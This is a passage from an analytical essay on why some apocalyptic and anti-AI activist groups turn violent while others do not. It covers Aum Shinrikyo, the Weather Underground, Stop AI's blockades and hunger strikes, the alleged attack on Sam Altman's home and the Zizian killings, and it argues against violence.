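Isolation has the most developed theory behind it. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that people rely on others to settle questions that evidence cannot, such as what is worth dying for. Someone who belongs to a family, a workplace and a political group hears several answers. When only the group is left, its members' agreement is the only answer available, and it can make killing seem required. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) keeps this idea in its revised list and adds social disconnection as a separate cause, because people who have lost their old ties are more open to new comrades and ideas.

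This fits the townhouse collective well, and the Weather Underground became more restrained as its leaders began looking outside the group again. But more than 1,000 renunciants lived in much the same isolation as Aum's killers, and only ten people carried out the subway attack. Perhaps a few dozen knew about the murders. Many followers stayed on after 1995, including the group's new spokesman, Hiroshi Araki, who had cut all ties with his family. Aum's successor organisation still had about 1,650 members in 2011. They remained devoted and fairly isolated, and have carried out no comparable attack, but Asahara was in prison and the authorities were watching them closely.

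Control by leaders seems to explain more about Aum. Asahara chose the killers, gave the orders and supplied the excuse, though some of the evidence for this comes from defendants who faced the death penalty and had a strong reason to present themselves as his instruments. Secrecy also mattered, because ordinary members could not object to murders they didn't know about. Internal brakes like those of the British animal liberationists only work if members find out what others are planning or have done. But strong leadership isn't dangerous in itself, since the Weather Underground's leaders used theirs to stop attacks on people.

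In both groups, the people planning violence came to hear less disagreement, but for different reasons. Weatherman's doubters could leave, and the members who stayed were more extreme on average, while Aum's doubters often could not leave and kept quiet. McCauley and Moskalenko note that devotion to comrades can keep people in a group even when leaving is physically easy, especially after some of those comrades have died or gone to prison. Kazuaki Okazaki, who took part in the Sakamoto murders, did leave Aum soon afterwards, but he did not confess until after the subway attack.

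Beliefs still mattered. Without Asahara's version of *poa*, his disciples would have needed some other reason to think murder was kind, and the Weather Underground's leaders changed one important belief when they changed their tactics. *Socioideology* (Ellenberg and Kruglanski, 2026) argues that ideology and social influence cannot be separated, though researchers have yet to test its model directly. The two were certainly connected in these cases. But the beliefs that changed along with the violence were about who could still be reached and what was permitted. Both the people who killed and those who did not continued to believe strongly that a catastrophe was coming.

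People often call both groups fanatical. One definition of ideological fanaticism combines certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas adds that fanatics need to treat a value as beyond question to maintain their sense of who they are, and feel threatened when other people don't share it. Fanatics in this sense resemble Atran's devoted actors, although a devoted actor can be a pacifist.

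Asahara's inner circle and the townhouse collective can fairly be called fanatical, but the word explains almost nothing, because it restates what needs explaining, their willingness to use any means. After 1970, the Weather Underground's leaders were still certain they were right and still saw the government as evil, yet they would not use some means.

### Groups that never turned violent

Aum's revered leader, closed community and prophecy of the end do not by themselves explain its violence, because many peaceful groups have had the same features. Jehovah's Witnesses, who number in the millions, expect Armageddon and have gone to prison in many countries for refusing to fight. In the United States, followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops in the fields. When nothing happened, they wept and went home, and some later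 founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Carthusian monks, whom nobody considers dangerous, give up their property, obey a superior and rarely see their families.

Most apocalyptic groups never turn violent, but there is no reliable figure for how many do, because calculating one would require a list of all such groups, and the small peaceful ones leave few records. *Disappearing Social Movements* covers 16 groups that had all gone underground. Like the two cases here, it can show what those groups had in common, but not how often groups with the same features stayed in the open. *Radicalization and Left-Wing Extremism* says that most people with radical ideologies never become violent extremists, and that there is little empirical research on how people come to left-wing radicalism.

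Comparing members within a single movement helps somewhat, because it includes people who did not turn violent. About one in 250 SDS members joined Weatherman, and few of those built bombs. Roughly one in 100 of Aum's renunciants took part in the subway attack. Even these comparisons are limited, since both movements are well documented only because some members became notorious.

The cases are therefore more useful for ruling out explanations of violence than for predicting it. They show that certainty about a coming catastrophe is not enough to make a group violent. They also suggest questions to ask about a closed group, such as whether members can leave safely and whether one person can suspend ordinary morality for the rest. A worrying answer would justify concern for the group's members, but nobody knows how many groups with equally worrying answers have never hurt an outsider.

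## Stop AI: hunger strikes, blockades and a founder's break with nonviolence

Stop AI has some of the features of a closed group. It is small, many of its members once lived together in a house in West Oakland, California, and it has warned on its website of human extinction within one to three years. But members elected their leader, and when one of the founders allegedly attacked a colleague in November 2025, the others expelled him and called the police. Members have also blocked doors, fasted and gone to jail, accepting hardship without hurting anyone.

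### A split over breaking the law

The founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met on PauseAI's chat server. Kirchner had been an electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student in Seattle. Reichstadter, who was in his forties, had left two teenage children in Miami to campaign in California. In 2022 he had already protested the Supreme Court's abortion ruling by chaining himself to a security fence and climbing a bridge in Washington.

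In February 2024 Kirchner worked with PauseAI's American branch on a lawful protest outside OpenAI. He and Reichstadter wanted to chain the company's doors shut, but PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI the same year.

The split resembled the one between Extinction Rebellion and Heathrow Pause. PauseAI could not stop the blockades, but it could make sure nobody carried them out in its name. The separation was less clear to outsiders because the names PauseAI and Stop AI are so similar, and PauseAI US still had to explain in 2025 that it did not work with Stop AI.

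Stop AI drew on the work of the political scientist Gene Sharp in its campaign to ban AI that is smarter than people. His 1973 catalogue of nonviolent tactics includes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. The group's policy therefore allows trespassing and blocking doors but forbids hurting anyone, including AI developers.

The group's language was much less restrained than its policy. City Journal, a conservative magazine, reports that at one of a series of protests called "Stop AI or We're All Going to Die", someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man. Kirchner said that OpenAI's executives should face charges for the attempted murder of eight billion people. Stop AI quoted him in a notice for its trial as saying that its members had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop the company.

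If people take such statements literally, violence can start to look like self-defence, which makes the rule against it harder to keep. City Journal goes further, arguing that Stop AI and Kirchner together came close to the exact conditions for creating an assassin. That overstates the evidence, because the other members heard and repeated the same slogans but kept to peaceful protest.

### Blocking OpenAI's doors

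Members blocked OpenAI's entrances several times between October 2024 and February 2025. On 22 February 2025, Reichstadter chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters while Kirchner addressed onlookers through a bullhorn. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

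The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* gives the prosecution's account. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They stayed in front of the door, and officers cited them. The chain was soon removed.

Chaining a door can endanger people who need to get out, but the risk was low because the offices were closed that day. The blockade was also easy to reverse. If it was a mistake, it mainly hurt the protesters, who faced criminal charges, and their allies, who risked losing public sympathy.

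Kirchner and Reichstadter had a co-defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. All three readily admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the risk of extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team walked onto a theatre stage where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving an interview, and served him with a subpoena to testify. A court threw out the subpoena the following month.

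Kaufmyn told reporters that she and the others saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she said, and asked what her listeners would do. It is a fair question, but someone who shares her belief might block a door, lobby a legislator or work on making AI safer, depending on what they expect to succeed and what they think is right.

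### The trial and the jail sentence

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that about 20 members attended a press conference beforehand and that no other news outlet did. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm.

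In California this defence requires, among other things, that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative and could reasonably believe that the act was necessary. The blockade fit these requirements poorly, because PauseAI's lawful campaign was an obvious alternative and, even if AI threatens everyone, chaining the door of a closed office was unlikely to delay its development. Kaufmyn could reply that lawful campaigns had not stopped the companies either, but that does not make a blockade more likely to succeed.

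Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for the defence. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She said the verdict "made me disappointed in humans".

According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the first of these charges because of concerns about free speech. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, which would drop to seven with credit for time served. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and either pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service.

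Kaufmyn, by then 69, reported to jail on 14 August. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) quotes her as saying she was "not the one that should be in jail". Many news reports called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. She may be the first to serve a sentence for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the same county's jail in December 2025, after police arrested him for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

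Supporters called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*. The comparison fits her willingness to accept punishment. But unlike Parks, who broke the segregation rule she was protesting against, Kaufmyn blocked a door and broke a trespassing law she had no particular objection to. That makes it harder to show a jury what is wrong with AI.

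At a press conference before she went to jail, Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its attention from AI executives to San Francisco's elected supervisors and had already begun demonstrating outside City Hall. She planned to lobby the supervisors and hoped to win over their president, Rafael Mandelman, an old acquaintance. She said the sentence had not deterred her and that she would keep organising even in jail.

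### Fasting outside the AI companies

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in September 2025, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could wipe out humanity, and call for an end to AI development. He stopped after 30 days without a reply from Amodei, saying his "body was beginning to shut down".

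In London that September, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. They made a more modest demand, that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly promise to stop releasing more advanced models if other companies also stopped. Both ended their fasts sooner than Reichstadter did. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that several news outlets covered the protests but neither company responded.

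Reichstadter has said he is away from his children because he wants to guarantee them a future. When he ended his fast, he wrote that people "who have everything at stake" could not stand by. The fast did not require him to injure anyone else. He was willing to damage his own health to make the point, though he stopped before it killed him.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who also worry about AI. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter said the fast would mostly attract attention from people who already agreed. The commenter suspected that it also served to show loyalty to other radicals, worried that publicity would encourage them to starve themselves too, and reported the post to the forum's moderators.

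The press coverage suggests that the fast reached people outside the movement, but it doesn't show that the fast persuaded them. The worry about imitation has more support, since others fasted in London that month and outside Anthropic a year later, though they may have had their own reasons. Hiding a fast from other activists would also hide it from friends who might persuade the person to eat.

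Another commenter was undecided about hunger strikes but thought effective altruists were too quick to dismiss them. There is little evidence on whether this kind of fast works. The companies' silence shows that the fasts failed to win their immediate demands, but it is little evidence of whether the fasts made outsiders take the danger more seriously.

One critic argued that the movement should assume that most people who risk their lives for it have miscalculated, especially when others who share their values disagree. This is close to the principle of conformity, the remedy for the unilateralist's curse. It applies less strongly to hunger strikes than to sabotage, because most of the harm falls on the person who chose to fast. Still, people desperate to do something may be bad judges of what their suffering will achieve, and not wanting them to die is itself a good reason for their colleagues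 to try to stop them.

Critics also objected that a hunger strike makes its target look like a villain for refusing a demand. One hunger striker replied that any protest implies its target is doing something wrong. That is true, but a fast adds a threat that the protester's health will suffer until the target gives in. The threat can be unfair to a company with good reasons to refuse. It also gives a fast its power, and protesters who have already tried leaflets and petitions may feel they have few other ways to get a company's attention.

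### The day Anthropic went public

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading in the largest stock market debut on record. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their own successors. The speakers included a former Anthropic researcher and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, so the protest drew people from outside Stop AI's usual circle.

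Around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Security guards could not persuade them to leave, and police began making arrests at about 2.30 pm. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of the blockaders, said that Anthropic was the company closest to recursive self-improvement and called its entrance "a crime scene".

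Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that officers planned to give them tickets and court dates and then release them. It also notes that Anthropic had warned investors in its IPO paperwork that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The protesters and Anthropic therefore agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagreed about whether to keep building it.

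Police in New York arrested at least four more people who tried to block the entrance to Nasdaq's building in Times Square. The organisers of that protest had a different concern, that a collapse in AI shares would damage ordinary workers' pensions (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). Combining the two sets of arrests would exaggerate how many people were breaking the law over the risk of extinction.

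### Elliot Callender's fast

Four days later Elliot Callender, who is 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the same Anthropic building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and said he would stop if the company met any one of them. Some conditions asked far more of Anthropic than others. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that Callender wanted the company to stop training and developing AI and to put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. He also wanted it to warn its users that AI might kill everyone.

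Callender would end the fast if any one of his conditions was met, so Anthropic could end it without closing down, and he could stop without having failed completely. He reportedly found some of the company's employees sympathetic when he talked to them outside. Several people joined his fast on Thanksgiving, and one supporter planned to fast for four days.

*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Callender said it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days, and that he planned to move on to OpenAI next. A fast of that length could kill him. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved to death in 1981 lasted between 46 and 73 days, and people can suffer permanent damage well before they die. On 2 December he was on his tenth day.

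*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates ascribe to the danger and their openness to drastic measures. Advocates can believe their own warnings and still think that a blockade or a fast would do no good, though critics sometimes treat the gap as evidence that they don't really believe them. The surveys of climate activists likewise found that the strongest believers were not consistently the most radical.

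### Kirchner's last week with Stop AI

Kirchner had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends say they believed him. They also describe him as hotheaded and under great strain. He often talked about his fear that AI would kill his sister. Sorgen, who had fallen into a deep depression after protesting against nuclear weapons as a young woman, sometimes urged him to calm down for the sake of the group.

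On 28 October 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who had joined that year. Hall and others wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner's warnings of death. Hall later said he thought this had made Kirchner feel betrayed and scared.

On Sunday 16 November, according to Hall and Kaufmyn, Kirchner became so upset about the wording for a demonstration that a planning meeting fell apart. He left, saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone. That evening, by Hall's account, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he was worried by Kirchner's behaviour, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault but went with Hall to hospital, where staff examined Hall for concussion.

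Hall says that on Monday morning Kirchner was apologetic but frustrated by the movement's slow progress. He allegedly told Hall, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the San Francisco police, but nothing seems to have come of it. According to Stop AI's statement, Kirchner accepted responsibility at a meeting on the day of the assault, so the exact order of events is uncertain. Over the next few days the group expelled him and otherwise tried to deal with the matter privately.

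| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 20 November, evening | Stop AI members were still in contact with Kirchner and, they later said, did not think he had a weapon or was an immediate threat |
| Friday 21 November, just before 4 am | Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI |
| Friday morning | After he missed a court hearing, members found his flat unlocked and empty, told the police again and warned AI companies |
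| Just before 11 am | Police received an emergency call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people at an address near OpenAI's offices |
| Friday afternoon | OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, and sent them pictures of the man |
| Saturday 22 November | Stop AI announced publicly that it had expelled Kirchner and that he might be a danger to himself or others |

Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". A police radio recording from that Friday also included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said the next day that it knew of no specific threat. City Journal reported that the group said he had wanted its money to buy a weapon, but in its statement the group said only that the colleague he allegedly assaulted feared he might get one.

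OpenAI's security team told staff that it saw no sign of an active threat, but advised them to take off their badges when leaving and not to wear clothes with the company's logo. Nobody reported an attack. The judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest that Friday because he had missed the hearing on the blockade charges.

Kirchner had taken his bicycle and left his laptop and phone behind. Kaufmyn and Sorgen thought he was probably camping somewhere. He was still missing in April 2026, and when Kaufmyn's trial began, she asked him on camera at her press conference to get in touch. That July, Kahan (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site Ynet, still described his disappearance as a mystery. The accounts of the assault, the threats and the remark about nonviolence remain allegations, and Kirchner has not given his side.

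### The restraints on Kirchner

Nobody knows whether Kirchner intended to attack anyone, so nobody can say that his colleagues prevented an attack. Each restraint can still be judged on whether it did what it was supposed to do.

Kirchner was a founder, but he could not spend the group's funds without someone else's help. Hall refused to help, which denied him one way to pay for whatever he was planning. He could still have used his own money, and this safeguard depended on Hall holding out during an alleged beating. Requiring several people to approve spending would put less pressure on any one of them.

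Expelling Kirchner meant he could no longer act in Stop AI's name, and it showed other members that the rule against violence applied to founders too. But it also separated him from people who knew him well and were watching for signs of danger. The British National Party lost its influence over Combat 18 in this way. Kirchner disappeared within days of his expulsion, though it's unclear whether the expulsion contributed.

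Stop AI tried to reduce this risk by staying in contact. In a public statement, the group told Kirchner that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". Some people in the wider movement thought this was too soft, and one said his work on AI had to be over for good. Barring him from activism was reasonable after the alleged assault. But someone who may be considering violence needs to believe he still has something to lose, so the group was right to leave him a way back.

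The group's first call to the police had no visible effect. By Friday afternoon, after the group had alerted the police again and contacted the companies, OpenAI was protecting its staff. The group could have warned the companies on Monday, when its members already knew about the alleged assault and the remark about nonviolence. But they did not consider Kirchner an immediate threat at that point, and a public accusation could have ruined his reputation if he was innocent. A private warning to company security teams would have carried less of that risk.

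Stop AI's members reported one of their founders to the police and to the companies they were campaigning against, though they knew of no definite plan. Even with the delay, this was difficult for friends to do. Mark Rudd of the Weather Underground, by contrast, knew about the plan to bomb the dance at Fort Dix and did not object.

The written policy did not stop Kirchner from abandoning nonviolence, if Hall's account is right. He reportedly complained that nonviolence was not working, which is also why some members of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee gave it up. A person who accepts nonviolence mainly as a means to win can drop it after losing patience. The policy still helped the rest of the group, because it gave them a clear reason to expel him without first arguing about whether violence was ever justified.

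Friendship did not restrain Kirchner either. Sorgen had urged him to tone things down, and an adviser to the group had also disagreed with him about its direction. The adviser later wrote that he felt responsible for not having seen that Kirchner might act out so badly. Friendship seems to have been more useful as a source of warning, because Hall and the others were close enough to Kirchner to hear what he was saying and notice when he disappeared.

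A shared belief in imminent extinction can't explain what happened either, because Kirchner's two co-defendants also held it. Kaufmyn went to jail for a peaceful blockade and made plans to win over city supervisors. Reichstadter went on hunger strike for a month and kept returning to the companies' doors. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner during 2025, though Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group when Kaufmyn's trial opened. Whatever his formal status, he kept protesting, so expulsion does little to restrain someone whose commitment is to the cause.

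By April, Stop AI had five co-leaders. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that nonviolent organising was all the more important because it could "give people something other than violence to do". It may well do that for people who would otherwise feel helpless. But Kirchner had been blocking doors and organising protests for more than a year, and had reportedly concluded that these tactics weren't enough. Another protest may help someone in that position less than time away from the campaign with people who don't expect him to save the world.

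## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the killings linked to the Zizians

Nobody reported an attack by Sam Kirchner after he disappeared. Less than five months later, early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he wanted to kill Altman and carried a document warning of human extinction.

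Six people had already died in violence linked to the Zizians, a small group that came out of the Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people worry about AI. The evidence that beliefs about AI caused these deaths is much weaker than it is for the attack on Altman's home, though commentators often mention them together.

### The case against Moreno-Gama

Villalobos (2026) gives the FBI's sworn account in *Criminal Complaint*. At about 3.37 am Moreno-Gama allegedly threw the device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 am he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter on him. Nobody was injured, and officials have not said whether Altman was at home.

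Police also found a three-part document with Moreno-Gama's name on it. The writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. He discussed "our impending extinction" and ended with a letter for Altman to read if Altman survived. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college that day.

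Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the second charge does not require a gun. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

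He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. Newsday (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May and that these charges carry sentences from 19 years to life.

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* covers a bail hearing later in May, at which the prosecutor said Moreno-Gama had spent weeks planning the attack. He had allegedly rented a car, got a gun and ammunition, driven from Texas and bought kerosene. His public defender, Diamond Ward, described a community college student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record, who had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and suffered from psychosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Both accounts could be true, since people with psychosis can still make plans. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama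 might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that the defendant has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which would mean treatment instead of a trial. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

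### Two years on PauseAI's server

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages there, had no role in the organisation, and took part in no campaigns or events. Moderators flagged one message as ambiguous and warned him.

That was apparently a December 2025 post in which he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder (2026) reports that a moderator told him calls for violence would lead to a ban. A warning was reasonable given what the moderators knew, since a volunteer urging people to phone their senators could have written the same sentence. His username, "Butlerian Jihadist", refers to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, but it was weak evidence that he was dangerous because the novels have many harmless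 fans.

Garry's List, a political website that blames talk of AI doom for the attack, says he held six "community roles" in PauseAI and was not a lone wolf. This may not contradict PauseAI's statement. A Discord role is a label attached to an account, and servers often let users choose roles for their country or interests, so having six would not make somebody an organiser.

He seems to have been more explicit elsewhere. A Substack account in his name posted about fears of extinction, though an FBI official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said investigators still had work to do on that material. The Independent's *Sam Altman suspect issued eerie warning to tech CEOs* (2026) says he reportedly mused in an online chat about "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. He introduced himself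 on Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to the group's statement, quoted by Goldman, he stopped posting after members told him it would.

None of this looks much like fusion with a movement. Thirty-four messages in two years is only about one every three weeks, whereas fused people usually want to do things for their group. He might have been fused with humanity or with the cause of preventing extinction, which would fit the claim at the end of the essay on the Substack account that "we are worth fighting for". But nobody has measured his fusion with anything, and psychosis, if the diagnosis is right, may explain more of what he allegedly did than any theory of ordinary commitment.

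It is not certain that he acted alone either. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes police records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle. Two days before the attack, a young woman phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him, and police wanted to identify her. He spent that night in Redding, more than 200 miles north, and the authorities have not said why. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and from what is publicly known, he looks most like a lone actor on the edge of the movement.

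A movement can't easily restrain such a person. Moreno-Gama had no cell whose members might have talked him out of the attack, and no money or title that PauseAI could have taken away. Both forums enforced their rules against violent talk, and he said less there. The rules kept threats off the forums, but they may also have hidden his thoughts from people who might have argued with him or called the police. A private conversation after the warning might have revealed more, although volunteers running a public server can't counsel everyone who writes something ominous.

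### PauseAI's rules and the response to the attack

PauseAI limits its volunteers much more tightly than Extinction Rebellion does. Volunteers for PauseAI US, its American branch, must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Holly Elmore, who heads the branch, told Goldman that it vets volunteers and closely controls its messages to avoid association with extreme views. Following a set of principles does not entitle anyone there to act in the group's name.

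PauseAI's code for protesters has eight commitments, including avoiding physical and verbal aggression, following the law, and immediately reporting threatening behaviour to organisers or the police. The last commitment, "action over doom", is to focus on solutions so that the atmosphere stays hopeful. This rule is unusual for a protest group, but sensible for people who often discuss extinction.

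A separate code covers all of PauseAI's events and online spaces. It bans threats, including sharing someone's private information, and names a safeguarding contact who receives reports. That person can restrict someone's access while looking into a concern, and may pass on information without consent if there is a risk of serious harm. Responses range from an informal chat to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. The code provides for an outside contact for complaints about senior leaders, but lists that person as "to be confirmed".

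Moreno-Gama never tried to organise anything as a PauseAI volunteer, which is when these rules would have helped, and anyone could join the public server. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

The movement's leading groups condemned the attack quickly. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and is PauseAI's largest single funder. He called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day and urged the police to hold those responsible to account, according to *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI said its leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence.

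PauseAI argued that without peaceful movements there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. The organisation has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the claim fits what is known about isolation in closed groups. The Altman case does little to support it, because Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful movement for two years and hardly took part.

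### The deaths linked to the Zizians

The name Zizian comes from Ziz LaSota, a computer programmer and blogger who moved to the Bay Area in the 2010s. LaSota took part in events run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches people to reason better, then came to see it and related AI safety organisations as corrupt. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others, all wearing masks and robes, for blocking the entrance to one of the centre's retreats. The circle around LaSota combined strict veganism with anarchist politics and unusual theories about the two halves of the brain. Some people whom reporters call Zizians reject the label.

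| When and where | Who died | Charges as they stood in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a tenant | Prosecutors allege that tenants attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot Borhanian. They charged two other tenants, Suri Dao and Somni Leatham, with her murder and with attempting to murder Lind |
| December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Nobody charged. Their daughter Michelle, who belonged to the circle, denies killing them |
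| January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder, charged with murder. Prosecutors allege that he killed Lind to stop him testifying about the 2022 attack |
| January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut, charged with murdering Maland during a traffic stop, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |

Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025 on charges that included trespassing and weapons offences. Federal prosecutors later charged LaSota with having guns while a fugitive. By late 2025 they had not charged LaSota with any of the killings, and none of the murder cases had gone to trial.

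Prosecutors say the violence in Vallejo arose first from a dispute over unpaid rent and then from an attempt to silence a witness. The Vermont shooting began when agents stopped a car. None of the victims worked on AI.

To explain the violence, many commentators point to LaSota's interest in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. One idea in the field is that people who are known never to give in to threats will receive fewer of them. Someone who applied this without limit might treat an eviction as blackmail and fight to the death over it. That could partly explain the attack on Lind, but nobody has shown that the people accused of it reasoned this way.

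The Zizian cases are better evidence of what can happen when a small group cuts itself off than of what a belief in extinction from AI leads to. Some writers blame the fear of AI, because LaSota had belonged to a community preoccupied with it. LaSota's blog did discuss AI catastrophe, but Snyder's open letter from jail to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did most to create the rationalist community, was largely a plea on behalf of animals. Thousands of other people read the same essays about AI and hurt nobody, and some of them had warned one another online about LaSota well before 2025.

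### Would a sincere believer turn to violence?

Critics of the AI safety movement often argue that its members can't mean what they say. Most people think it is right to kill a gunman who is about to shoot a crowd. The critics reason that anyone who sincerely believes AI executives are about to cause the deaths of eight billion people should be willing to kill them too, yet hardly any members are. Others use the same argument to conclude that the believers are dangerous and that more of them will eventually act on their convictions.

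Whoever wrote the document found on Moreno-Gama seems to have accepted this argument, since the document presents violence as proof of sincerity. Members of the Weather Underground's townhouse collective also had to prove their sincerity. If people taunt activists for being too peaceful, someone may take it as advice.

The argument fails first on moral grounds. Someone may kill in defence of others only if the danger is close, nothing milder would stop it, and killing probably would. The gunman in the crowd meets all three conditions, but none clearly applies to a chief executive whose company may some day build a dangerous system, with the help of thousands of colleagues and the permission of a government that voters can replace. Many people also think that murdering someone for what they may cause is wrong however high the stakes. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions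 for an AI pause* says that the attacks on Altman run against the group's aims but "more to the point, they are morally wrong". This moral objection is a sturdier position than the tactical nonviolence that Kirchner allegedly gave up.

If the activists are right about AI, violence would probably also make extinction more likely. If Altman were killed, OpenAI would appoint another chief executive, and its competitors in the United States and China would carry on. Suppose that an attack has a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a 50 per cent chance of raising it by half a point because it discredits the people asking for regulation. On average, it raises the risk by 0.24 points. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 19 million expected deaths.

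These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why higher stakes don't strengthen the case for violence. Raising the stakes multiplies the harm from a backlash as much as the benefit of success, so the case depends on whether the attack would help at all. Expecting AI to cause extinction gives someone no special insight into that. An attacker would no doubt choose more hopeful numbers, but the unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust those numbers.

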